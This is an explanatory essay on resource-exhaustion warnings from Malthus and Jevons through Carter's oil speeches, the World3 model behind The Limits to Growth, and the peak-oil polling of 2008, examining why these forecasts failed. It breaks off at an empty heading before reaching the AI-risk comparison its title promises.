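# Resource-exhaustion warnings from Limits to Growth to peak oil, and what they show about AI risk

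## The warnings and who believed them

Resource-exhaustion warnings are forecasts that a growing population or economy will use up something it needs, usually food, metals or fuel. People have made such forecasts for more than two centuries, but they were most widely believed between about 1968 and 2010. In those years many scientists, a sitting American president and majorities in most of the countries polled expected oil or other essentials to run short, and some expected industrial society to collapse as a result. Many of the forecasts included dates, most of which have passed without the shortage. This is chiefly because of adaptation, meaning any change people make in response to a growing problem, such as finding more, using less, switching materials, inventing or regulating. The errors are puzzling because the forecasters were mostly competent and worked from official figures, and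 critics were telling them about adaptation at the time. Sceptics about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the record as a reason to discount warnings about AI.

### From Malthus to the first oil scares

In 1798 Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that an unchecked population multiplies by a constant ratio, while its food supply grows at best by a constant amount. If population doubles every 25 years, as Malthus supposed, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 while food runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and after 225 years the ratio of population to food is 512 to 10. Malthus expected hunger, disease or late marriage to hold population down long before then, so the essay does not predict a famine by any particular date. Later forecasters took from it the idea that exponential growth runs into a limit that does not grow exponentially.

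William Stanley Jevons applied the mechanism to British coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and thought that exhaustion would show itself as a rising price, as miners followed the seams deeper. He cared about how soon coal would become expensive, and he thought his opponents had miscalculated by assuming that consumption would stay at its present rate. It was growing by about 3.5% a year. *The Coal Question* (2012), a blog essay named after the book, retraces his correction and shows that at this rate of growth the coal would last a little less than a century. Because the growth is exponential, consumption doubles about every 20 years, and a deposit large enough for 800 years of constant use lasts only 98.

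Jevons then rejected the possible remedies. Better engines would increase total coal consumption, since cheaper power would make coal worth burning in more places (economists still call this the Jevons paradox). No equally powerful substitute was likely to appear, and imports could not fill the gap. Jevons warned of the end of the country's "present progressive condition", but expressly not the end of the nation, which is a more modest conclusion than its reputation suggests. The government took the matter seriously enough to appoint a commission of enquiry, which estimated that the seams would be exhausted in 1988, according to *The Coal Question (1865)*, a retrospective in the French journal *Futuribles*.

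British coal output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data, well within the century that Jevons allowed. By 2025 it had fallen to 120,000 tonnes. The energy department's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (DESNZ, 2026) attributes the collapse in supply since 2000 to reduced demand. Gas, nuclear power and renewables had displaced coal from electricity generation, as *DUKES 2025 Chapter 2* (DESNZ, 2025) sets out, and the last coal-fired power station closed on 30 September 2024. Carbon Brief's *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low* estimates that British coal demand in 2025 was the lowest since 1600. Jevons was right that growth would end, but Britain did not sink into poverty for want of coal, because the substitutes he had thought improbable arrived. So, for a time, did imports, which overtook domestic output in 2001.

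American officials had a similar scare over oil. In 1909 a newspaper in Titusville, Pennsylvania, where the country's oil rush had begun, reported a forecast by the United States Geological Survey (USGS) that petroleum supplies would run out within 30 years. Drillers then found more oil farther west, and later forecasts of the same kind did not come true either.

### Reserves, resources and the arithmetic of running out

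The simplest forecast of exhaustion divides a stock by a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. Copper will serve as an example. The world's copper reserves hold 980 million tons, which is a stock, and its mines produce about 23 million tons a year, which is a flow; both figures come from Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a USGS summary. Division gives 43 years. If mine output grows, the answer shrinks. For a stock S, a present yearly flow F and a yearly growth rate g, the stock lasts

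T = ln(1 + gS/F) / ln(1 + g)

years. With growth of 3% a year, T comes to 28.

The 43-year and 28-year figures can't be used to predict when copper will run out, because reserves include only the known deposits that miners can extract at a profit with present prices and technology. Resources also include deposits that are undiscovered or unprofitable today, as long as geologists think they exist in extractable form. Suppose a known deposit holds 10 million tons of copper that would cost $9,000 a ton to extract. If copper sells for $8,000 a ton, the deposit counts only as a resource. If the price rises to $10,000, the deposit joins the reserves, and world reserves grow by 10 million tons without any new discovery.

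Flanagan gives 1.5 billion tons of copper in identified resources as of 2015 and an estimated 3.5 billion more in undiscovered ones, together about five times the reserves. Those 5 billion tons would last 217 years at constant output, but only 68 if output grew 3% a year. The forecasters had good reason to worry about growth, because when output grows exponentially, a stock five times as large lasts much less than five times as long.

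Reserves also change over time, and they usually grow. According to USGS (2026), world copper reserves were about 280 million tons in 1970. Miners have since produced about 712 million tons, more than two and a half times that amount, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Even the 1970 estimate of resources, 1.6 billion tons, now looks small. The USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. Companies have to drill to prove that ore is worth mining, and drilling costs money, so they prove what their business needs and leave the rest for later. The published totals are also rougher than they look, because the USGS does not measure reserves itself and some national figures are old and have not been revised for lack of new information.

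Copper is still finite, and reserves can fall as well as rise. But dividing reserves by yearly use mostly measures how far ahead mining companies have found it worthwhile to explore.

### *The Limits to Growth* and its readers

The modern wave of warnings began in 1968, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Instead, the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. The Club of Rome, also founded in 1968, sponsored the best-known warning, *The Limits to Growth*.

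The Club of Rome's founders were well connected. Aurelio Peccei was an Italian industrialist, and Alexander King was head of science at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. They brought European scientists and economists together in Rome for two days in April 1968. According to *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026), the meeting reached no consensus but left behind a core group that meant to reach leaders directly. One long-time member described the method as "whispering into the ears of those in power", and several heads of state attended the annual meetings during the 1970s. In 1970 a $200,000 grant from the Volkswagen Foundation paid for a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build World3, a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. The team published a popular account, *The Limits to Growth*,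 in March 1972. They warned that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would then most probably decline suddenly and uncontrollably.

Estimates of the book's sales vary widely. Dartmouth Library's *The Limits to Growth* gives more than 10 million copies in 28 languages, and American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) also gives 10 million. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's four authors, gave a much lower figure in an interview, the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025). He said that he and his co-author Dennis Meadows believe the printers made three to four million copies, and that the 30 million on Wikipedia is wrong. Randers had no obvious motive to shrink the number, so his figure deserves some weight, though it is a recollection. By any of these counts, the book sold remarkably well for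 one about a computer model. In the Netherlands alone, it sold hundreds of thousands of copies within weeks.

Sales are poor evidence of belief, however, and hostility to the book drove some of these sales. Randers recalls the reception in Washington as "savagely critical" and thinks the anger made the book famous, because people wanted to know what MIT scientists could have said to provoke it. The Club of Rome, which sponsored the work, also needed persuading. When the team presented a first version in 1971, the club's members were unimpressed and thought the model missed the problems they cared about.

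Economists were especially scathing. Wilfred Beckerman devoted an inaugural lecture at University College London to attacking the book, which he called "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". Several economists from Columbia University, writing in the *New York Times*, dismissed it as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Purvis, who reports both verdicts in *The Limits to Growth*, thinks the first reviewers relied more on prejudice than on study of the model. The timing lends him some support, since the full technical report did not appear until two years later. But careful criticism came quickly too. By 1973 a group at the University of Sussex had published *Models of Doom*, a rebuttal longer than the book itself, and the economist William Nordhaus had written what American Scientist calls a blistering review of the earlier model from which World3 was developed.

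In 1972, Randers thought resource scarcity was the central problem. He now says that the world will not run out of food or minerals, and that the danger is burning fossil fuels.

### The American government

President Jimmy Carter (1977) took the warnings to prime-time television on 18 April 1977 in *The Energy Problem*. He told Americans that energy was the greatest challenge the country would face in their lifetimes, except for preventing war. He said the oil and natural gas that supplied 75% of the country's energy were "simply running out". World oil demand was about 60 million barrels a day and growing by about 5% a year, so by his account producers would have to find the equivalent of another Saudi Arabia every three years just to keep up.

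Carter then said that if consumption kept rising by 5% a year, the world could use up all its proven reserves of oil by the end of the 1980s. Even if the arithmetic holds, this repeats the copper mistake, because proven reserves are an inventory that companies keep refilling. Carter nevertheless treated it as a fact that "we are running out of petroleum". He said world output could probably rise for another six or eight years, but at some point in the 1980s it would be unable to rise any further.

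Much of Carter's speech was conditional, describing what would happen "if we do not act", and such a forecast is hard to judge once people have acted. Firey (2017), a critic writing on the fortieth anniversary, therefore went too far in judging that nearly everything in the speech had proved wrong. But the ceiling on world output was not conditional, since Carter said that there was no choice about it, and it was wrong, because the world now produces far more than 60 million barrels a day.

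Judging by Carter's own words, the country only partly believed him. In the speech, he concedes that some viewers may doubt the shortage is real, and that many suspect someone is keeping oil and gas off the market. Congress was also slow to act. A year later, in *National Energy Plan Remarks Urging Congressional Action on the Plan*, Carter (1978) complained of twelve wasted months. By the time of his *Energy Address to the Nation* (Carter, 1979), legislators had debated for 18 months without adopting the proposals on oil.

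In May 1977 President Carter asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, for a one-year study of population, resources and the environment to the end of the century. The study took more than three years, according to Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, and the *Global 2000 Report to the President* appeared in July 1980 as a short summary and a 766-page technical volume. Thirteen agencies contributed, including the Department of Agriculture and the Central Intelligence Agency. The organisers decided early on to rely as far as they could on the agencies' existing projections and methods, so the report is unusually good evidence of what official Washington expected. It projected that, if present trends continued, the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted, less stable ecologically and more vulnerable to disruption, and that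 people would be poorer in many ways despite greater output. Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* reported that the American government had added its "full voice" to the warnings for the first time.

At about the same time, Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought it highly likely that world oil production would increase little or not at all up to 2000. Their reasons differed from Carter's. Recent events in the Middle East had persuaded them that foreign oil was far more precarious than the physical resource base suggested, a political concern that did not depend on oil running out.

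*Global 2000* met organised opposition within months. The economist Julian Simon attacked it so sharply that Time ran a second article on the report, *Simon Says*. A later and equally hostile account, the Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, lists the futurist Herman Kahn and the microbiologist René Dubos among the dissenters. In 1984 Simon and Kahn published a book-length reply, *The Resourceful Earth*, which reversed the report's opening sentence nearly clause by clause, predicting a world that would be less polluted, more stable and less vulnerable.

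### What the public thought in 2008

By the 2000s the worry had narrowed to oil and was known as peak oil, a name that came from forecasts the geophysicist M. King Hubbert began making in the 1950s. For *World Publics Say Oil Needs to Be Replaced as Energy Source* (2008), WorldPublicOpinion.org, a research project managed from the University of Maryland, polled 14,896 people between 10 January and 29 February 2008. They lived in 16 nations that together held 58% of the world's population. Respondents chose between two assumptions that governments might use for planning. On average, 70% chose the assumption that oil was running out and a major effort to replace it was necessary, while 22% chose the assumption that enough new oil would be found for it to remain a primary source of energy.

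| Country | Oil is running out and needs replacing |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 97% |
| France | 91% |
| Mexico | 83% |
| China | 80% |
| United States | 76% |
| India | 54% |
| Russia | 53% |
| Nigeria | 45% |

Nigeria, an oil exporter, was the only country where a majority (53%) expected enough new oil. Americans were also unusual in that only 41% thought their government was assuming that oil would run out and acting accordingly, as Common Dreams (2008) reported.

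These are large majorities, but the question joined two claims, one about geology and one about policy. A respondent who wanted to replace oil because of climate change but had no opinion about how much was left would naturally have picked the first statement. The project's director, Steven Kull, acknowledged that climate concerns might explain some of the consensus. Reuters reported, in a story carried in UNIAN's *Oil running out as prime energy source*, that 70% of respondents believed oil supplies "had peaked", although the poll had not asked them that.

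A second question, about price, is easier to interpret. Of those interviewed, 79% expected oil to cost more in ten years, and 55% expected it to cost much more. In early 2018 crude oil sold for less than it had during the interviews, even before adjusting for inflation.

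## How the World3 model produces collapse

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, is far more elaborate than President Carter's arithmetic because its parts affect one another. The MIT team eventually published the equations, so anyone can see how the model produces collapse and which assumptions the result depends on.

### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

World3 uses system dynamics, a method developed by Jay Forrester, an MIT electrical engineer who had worked on automatic control before joining the university's management school in 1956. According to American Scientist, Forrester thought that companies hired and laid off staff in waves because managers reacted too late, or too strongly, to changes in sales. He later modeled cities, and *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) reports that he found nearly every measure that relieved an urban problem in the short run did harm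 in the long run.

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, the flows that fill or drain them, and rules that make the flows depend on the stocks. At each time step the computer recalculates every stock:

new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

In a bank account that pays 7% interest, $100 becomes $107 after one year and $114.49 after two. The interest enlarges the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. This is a positive feedback loop, and it produces exponential growth. A negative feedback loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Many loops also contain a delay, such as the fifteen years or so before a newborn can have children.

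Forrester addressed the Club of Rome in June 1970 and sketched a model of the world, World2, on the flight home. It had five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Forrester published it in *World Dynamics* (1971), while his former student Dennis Meadows assembled the team that expanded it into World3. Hecox considered the two models essentially the same in structure and conclusions, so most criticism of World2 also applies to World3.

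World3 has about 150 equations, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest link the parts of the model, using more than 400 constants and table entries. In the population sector, people are born, age and die. The birth rate falls as industrial output per person rises, after a delay of a generation or two, and the death rate depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. In the industrial sector, factories and machines produce goods, including new machines. Farm output depends on the area of arable land and on the amount of fertiliser and machinery that industry supplies. The resources sector combines oil, coal, iron, copper and every other non-renewable material into a single stock, which can only fall. Pollution is also a single stock, which industry and farming add to and natural processes slowly reduce.

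Some of the links between sectors rest on good data and others on guesses. The team had almost no global figures for the effect of pollution on lifespan. *The Limits to Growth* explains that they drew a curve on which ten times the level of pollution at the time would hardly shorten lives and a hundred times would shorten them greatly. They tried other curves, but the model behaved much the same, so they kept their guess. They thought the pattern of loops determined whether the model would level off or collapse, and the exact numbers mainly affected when.

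### The standard run

The standard run is the World3 scenario in which 1972 trends and policies continue. It starts in 1900 and roughly matches history up to 1970, with population rising from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion. The team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough non-renewable resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. They considered this optimistic, and for most metals it exceeded the reserves in their own table, which would have lasted 36 years for copper and 23 for zinc.

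The collapse begins in mining. Miners take the rich ores first, so as the stock shrinks, each ton of metal or fuel takes more machinery to extract. A growing share of industry's capital goes to extraction, leaving less to make everything else, including new machines.

To use invented numbers, suppose an economy has 1,000 machines, 50 of them wear out each year, and every ten machines outside mining make one new machine a year. If mining occupies 50 machines, the other 950 make 95 new ones, and the total grows by 45. If mining occupies 500, the other 500 make 50, just enough to replace those that wear out. If mining needs 600, the other 400 make 40, and the economy loses ten machines that year. The following year it has fewer machines and poorer ore, so it loses more.

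Industrial output then falls. Farming and services decline as farms lose fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and hospitals lose equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, because many people are young and habits about family size change slowly, so there is less food for more people. Eventually hunger and poor health care raise the death rate, and population falls.

The team called the exact timing of these events meaningless and left the vertical scales off their graphs, but they wrote that, without major change, growth would "certainly" stop within a hundred years. Later researchers, including Herrington (2022) in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared World3 scenarios with data.

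Prices enter the standard run only indirectly. The team described the growing need for mining machinery as a rise in resource prices, but World3 has no price signal, so higher prices do not give producers and users a reason to respond to scarcity. Resource use per person depends on industrial output per person, climbing steeply as countries industrialise and then flattening. Higher prices do not themselves reduce it, and scarcity does not encourage people to switch to a different material, fuel or method.

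The team did include both of these responses in a separate model of a single metal, chromium. Known chromium reserves would have lasted about 400 years at constant use, but only 95 if use kept growing by 2.6% a year. In the simulation, better mining methods hold the price down for decades. Then the price rises, users economise and switch to other metals, and chromium remains affordable for 125 years in all. Doubling the reserves adds only 20 years.

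The users of chromium in the simulation switch to something else and do not suffer a collapse, so the result supports the team's pessimism less than it seems to. In World3 there is nothing else to switch to, because every non-renewable material is already in a single stock. Combining the materials is generous in one respect, since it lets coal replace copper, but it rules out any replacement from outside the stock, such as sunlight.

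### What happened when the team changed the assumptions

The team then tested whether better technology would prevent the collapse. They altered the model by hand, adding one improvement after another. Each improvement took effect in 1975, except the doubling of resources.

| Run | Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources for 250 years at 1970 use | Resource depletion |
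| Doubled resources | Resources for 500 years | Pollution |
| Recycling | Doubled resources; resource use per unit of industrial output cut to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution control | The same, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Higher yields | The same as pollution control, and farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Birth control | The same as pollution control, and perfect voluntary birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
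| Everything combined | All of these improvements | Eroded land, depletion and pollution together, before 2100 |

Doubling the resources doesn't prevent collapse, because industry grows for a few more years, uses up most of the extra stock, and emits more pollution than the environment can absorb. If pollution is controlled, population grows until it occupies all the arable land. Capital then moves from industry to farming to raise yields, so industry has less to invest and shrinks. If yields are doubled, the world's average industrial output per person briefly comes close to the American level of 1970. But industry grows fourfold, which cancels the fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

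The team thought a cut to a quarter was more than the world could expect, because cleaning up pollution becomes more expensive the further it goes. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost a hundred times as much as removing 30% of it. In one American city, cutting sulphur dioxide by 5% and airborne particles by 22% would have cost $50,000, while cutting them by 48% and 69% would have cost $26 million.

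The model stayed stable only when the team deliberately ended growth in both population and industry, since holding just one constant still led to collapse. In one stable run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces worn-out machines. Ending growth was not enough without technology, so the team kept the fourfold cuts in resource use and pollution. They also had society prefer services to manufactured goods, protect its soil, build machines to last, and put capital into food production even where it was unprofitable. Average income in this run settles at about $1,800 a person, three times the world average of the time and half the American average. People live to nearly 70, and resources decline slowly.

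In a milder version, couples want two children on average and no one forces births to equal deaths. When the team postponed this version's policies from 1975 to 2000, the model world used as many resources in those 25 years as it would otherwise have used in 125.

*Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel, repeated the proposal, and this time the living standard it implied became an issue. The book recommended an industrial output of $350 per person a year and claimed that this could provide the material comforts of Europe. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), the Yale economist William Nordhaus read the figure as total income and noted that the average in rich countries was $20,170. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to a total income of about $1,900 in 1990, which was still less than half the world average.

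### The argument for collapse

The team's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Population and industry grow exponentially unless something stops them.
2. The resources, the land and the environment's capacity to absorb waste are finite.
3. The signal that a limit is near arrives late, or people act on it late.
4. Technology can postpone the meeting with a limit but cannot prevent it.

If all four are true, the result is overshoot, meaning growth past the level the world can sustain, and then decline. The critics accepted more of this than their tone suggested.

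### Exponential growth and the missing data

World population was growing by 2.1% a year in 1970, and industrial output had recently been growing by about 7%, so the first premise was accurate at the time. Critics doubted that it would stay accurate. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, whom Hecox quotes, pointed out that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. World3 allows births to fall as people become richer, but Hecox notes that it makes this fall depend on industrial growth and leaves out the possibility that a poor country could lower its birth rate with a vigorous family-planning programme.

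Nordhaus attacked the evidence for World2 more broadly in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He complained that no relationship or variable in the model came from actual data. As an example, he plotted Forrester's rule for births against figures on birth rates and income in several countries, and the two clearly disagreed.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had isolated one equation from the model and held food, crowding and pollution constant, although in real countries these change with income. When they ran the whole model, birth rates broadly matched the data. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the book, reports the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and adds that both teams of modellers had calibrated their models to historical data.

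Forrester had the stronger argument here, because one rule from a model can't be tested against data in which everything else varies too. But many different models would broadly match a falling trend, so such a match is weak evidence for any one of them. By 1992 Nordhaus accepted that the Meadows team had calibrated some equations, including those for population, though he still objected that they had not used standard statistical methods to estimate how people behave. Brian Hayes, who translated the program line by line for American Scientist, also found the team casual about gathering data and openly hostile to statistics.

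### Finite limits

Hardly anyone disputed the second premise. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, called the existence of ultimate limits incontrovertible, but thought imminent ones "unproven and unprovable". *Five Tools for Going Forward*, a review of the 1992 sequel in the London Review of Books, called it banal to say that limits exist. It repeated Wilfred Beckerman's joke that the world has survived perfectly well without Beckermonium, a mineral that an ancestor of his failed to discover in the 19th century. According to the review, then, exhausting a mineral cannot leave people worse off than they were before its discovery.

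That reasoning doesn't account for how collapse happens in World3. A society that discovers a useful mineral builds factories and farms that need it, and its population grows to match. If the mineral then runs out, the larger population remains.

Nordhaus took limits more seriously than the joke does, and showed how pollution could impose one even if resources were plentiful. Suppose that each unit of output Y releases a fixed amount v of a pollutant, that nature removes a fraction a of the accumulated pollutant each year, and that disaster follows if the accumulated amount exceeds P*. The accumulated amount stops rising when nature removes as much as industry emits, so the largest output that the world can sustain is

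Y* = aP*/v

If population keeps growing beneath this ceiling, income per person falls, and only technology that reduces v helps. Nordhaus applied the formula to carbon dioxide, assuming that doubling its concentration would be catastrophic. The world could then emit about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, only a quarter more than it did in 1992. He added that no one had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

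### Late signals

World3 overshoots instead of levelling off because of delays. The team compared the problem to driving. A driver can cope with the lag between seeing an obstacle and stopping if the car is not going too fast. A blindfolded driver who relies on a passenger's instructions has to go even more slowly, because the lag is longer.

Their best example of a delayed response was the insecticide DDT, which passes through air, water and plankton before it reaches fish. The team simulated a gradual reduction in its use from 1970 to zero in 2000. In the simulation, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the reduction began and didn't return to its 1970 level until 1995. Population also responds slowly, and can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples begin to average fewer than two children.

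Several contributors to *Models of Doom*, the Sussex group's rebuttal, thought that World3 left out the human response. The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that people can change their social arrangements dramatically when they find their constraints intolerable. Marstrand and Sinclair objected that the model's single global pollutant draws attention away from particular kinds of pollution that are urgent and still soluble. Hecox, who reports these criticisms, agreed that the model contained no social adaptation, but thought the critics had not explained why they ignored the time people take to recognise a problem.

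Hecox's reply works much better for pollution than for minerals. A mining company regularly learns how rich its ore is and what the next ton will cost to extract. The damage from a pollutant like DDT may appear years after its release, and the polluter usually doesn't pay for it. Yet a mineral shortage causes the collapse in the standard run, the most famous scenario, and the case for a late signal is weaker for minerals.

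Nordhaus also objected that overshoot is unsurprising in any system with so many interacting equations, so its appearance in World3 is weak evidence that the real world tends to overshoot.

The World3 team expected people's values and habits to change greatly once incomes began to fall, but did not try to model this. They therefore claimed that each graph was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. The decline after that point assumes that people keep behaving as they did while the economy was growing.

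### Whether technology only postpones collapse

The fourth premise matters most, because without it the other three do not lead to collapse. The team inferred it from their technology runs, all of which ended badly. Nordhaus answered that they could hardly have ended otherwise. He identified four "lethal conditions", each of which leads to stagnation or decline if technology stands still:

- Industry cannot do without an exhaustible resource. Output eventually falls as fast as the supply of that resource.
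- Farming cannot do without land, and the land is fixed. Income per person eventually falls as fast as population grows.
- Population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, which drives income back down.
- Output releases a pollutant in fixed proportion, and the pollutant is catastrophic above some level.

Nordhaus judged that World3 met all four conditions. Doubling the stock of resources removes none of them, so it can only change the date of the decline.

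Nordhaus then built a small model in which technology improves steadily and people can replace scarce resources with labour and machinery. Labour receives 60% of income, capital 20%, and land and natural resources 10% each. Population grows by 1% a year, and each year the world uses 0.5% of the resources that remain. Income per person rises as long as the yearly rate of technical progress, h, exceeds the combined drag from land and resources:

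h > (0.2 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.005) = 0.0025

The first product is the share of land and resources together, multiplied by population growth. The second is the share of resources alone, multiplied by the rate at which they decline. The people in this model therefore grow richer for ever if technical progress exceeds about 0.25% a year, and eventually die out if it is slower. Progress in developed countries had historically been 1% to 2% a year, but World3 leaves it out.

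This is a serious flaw in World3, but it does not prove that growth can continue. Nordhaus's threshold is so low because his formula lets labour and machinery replace resources without limit. If each unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, technical progress has to make up for both the entire yearly decline in supply and population growth. With the same numbers, that requires progress of 1.5% a year, which is in the middle of the historical range, whereas Nordhaus's threshold is far below it. His calculation also leaves out pollution. "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it", Nordhaus wrote. He did not claim to have settled the dispute, which he thought only evidence about substitution and technical progress could decide.

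The Sussex group ran a similar test on the MIT model itself. They let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by a constant percentage every year, instead of improving once and then staying fixed. When the improvements kept pace with the growth in consumption, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

The formula for the life of a stock shows why yearly improvement makes so much difference. If a stock equals 250 years of present use and industrial output grows by 4% a year, the stock lasts 61 years with no improvement. Doubling the stock extends this to 78 years, and a single cut in resource use per unit of output to a quarter extends it to 95. But if resource use per unit falls by 5% every year, total use shrinks by 1.2% a year, and the world never consumes more than 83 years' worth of the stock at the present rate of use. If resource use per unit falls by only 2% a year,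 total use still grows, and the stock runs out after 92 years. The Sussex result therefore requires improvement to keep up with growth for as long as growth lasts, which is a demanding condition.

Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, described two modified versions of the model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated the case for it.

The Meadows team anticipated the complaint about technology. *The Limits to Growth* explains that World3 has no single variable for technology because contraceptive pills, high-yield grains and offshore drilling rigs affect different parts of the world system. The team preferred to represent each technology separately, and the original equations already included the new grain varieties of the 1960s.

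They also insisted that progress has a cost. To increase world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, farmers raised annual spending on tractors by 63%, annual investment in nitrate fertiliser by 146% and annual pesticide use by 300%. The team expected the next 34% to cost even more. In the model for the 1992 sequel, they reduced the resources needed per unit of output, lowered birth rates and let industry invest in pollution control. But according to Nordhaus, they still ruled out continuing technical progress, and the results hardly changed.

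The food figures show that progress was expensive, but not that it would stop. The 1% to 2% that Nordhaus cited measures output per unit of all inputs, so it already allows for the extra tractors and fertiliser, though not for damage from the pesticides. Evidence from American mines and wells was mixed. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour of work fell by 3.5% a year in oil and gas, which Nordhaus thought was partly due to the exhaustion of good deposits. In copper mining it rose by 6% a year, although by the team's own index the known reserves of 1970 would have lasted only 21 years if use had kept growing.

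## Whether Limits to Growth made a forecast that failed

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that oil would run out or industrial society would collapse by about 2000, though critics often say it did. Its defenders add that the collapse it did describe is not yet due. This does not settle how well the book has held up, because it contains several kinds of statements, which have to be checked against later events in different ways.

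A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain time, and it is wrong if that doesn't happen. A conditional projection is a claim only about what would follow from certain assumptions, such as "If oil use grows by 3.9% a year and no one finds more oil, the known reserves will last 20 years." Finding a new oilfield does not make this projection false, though it may make it useless. A warning is about a harm that people can still prevent, and if they do prevent it, the fact that it didn't happen is not evidence against the warning.

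The team distinguished between projections and exact predictions. In one table they extended each country's economic growth to 2000, which gave an income of $23,200 a person for Japan and $100 for China, and added that these values would almost certainly not come true. They called World3's graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", like predicting that a ball thrown into the air will rise, slow down and fall, without knowing how high it will go. The introduction to *The Limits to Growth* describes the whole model as a preliminary attempt.

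Other passages in Limits to Growth were bolder. The book forecast about 7 billion people by 2000 unless death rates rose sharply, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. It also projected a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if population growth and the land needed to feed each person stayed the same. Both changed, so the projection was not strictly false, but anyone who had used it to plan for 2000 would have been badly misled.

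The main conclusion of Limits to Growth was a forecast that growth would stop within a hundred years, by 2072, unless society made major changes. The book also predicted that most minerals would be extremely costly by then, whatever people discovered, recycled or substituted, as long as demand kept growing exponentially.

### The table of reserve lifetimes

The charge about oil comes from a table of 19 metals and fuels. For each one, the team took the known reserves and yearly use from the US Bureau of Mines and divided. Petroleum reserves were 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at constant use. The team then allowed for growth. If s is the lifetime at constant use and r is the yearly growth rate, the reserves last

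t = ln(1 + rs) / r

years. This is the formula used earlier for copper, rewritten for growth that compounds continuously. The Bureau expected oil use to grow by 3.9% a year, so

t = ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039 ≈ 20 years.

To allow for discoveries, the team also multiplied the reserves by five:

t = ln(1 + 0.039 × 155) / 0.039 ≈ 50 years.

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
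|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Iron | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

Counted from 1970, the petroleum figures have oil running out in 2001, 1990 and 2020, so it is easy to see how readers turned them into dates. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article that took the book to mean that only 550 billion barrels remained and would run out by 1990. The article evidently used the 20-year figure, and it got the quantity wrong.

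Graham Turner, then a researcher at Australia's national science agency, wrote the best-known reconstruction of how the charge spread. *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner 2008) found an early version in the 1972 *New York Times* review. By 2002, even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the claim that the book had concluded the world would collapse by 2000. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) reports that Ugo Bardi traces the popular version to "Dr. Doom", a 1989 *Forbes* article.

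Turner complains that critics quote the lifetimes of the known reserves and ignore the longer ones, which allow for discoveries. The complaint is fair, but the longer lifetimes support the book less than Turner suggests. If they are read as exhaustion dates, gold would have run out in 1999, mercury in 2011, silver in 2012, copper in 2018, natural gas in 2019, petroleum and zinc in 2020, and aluminium in 2025, yet producers still extract all eight.

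The petroleum line was roughly right as a projection. Oil consumption grew by only about 1.4% a year between 1970 and 2000, and at that rate the formula gives 26 years. By the mid-1990s the world had burned more than the 455 billion barrels known in 1970. Oil did not run out, because companies had added new reserves in the meantime.

The team is partly to blame for the misreading. They called the figure that assumed growing use the "probable lifetime" of a resource, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" if use kept growing at its present rate. They cautioned only afterwards that real availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, demand and substitution. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* correctly specifies "known" copper reserves when repeating the 36-year figure, but still presents it as a measure of how dire the team thought the situation was.

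The standard run assumed 250 years of resources and used none of these lifetimes. Turner points out that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every scenario in the book.

### Comparisons with what happened

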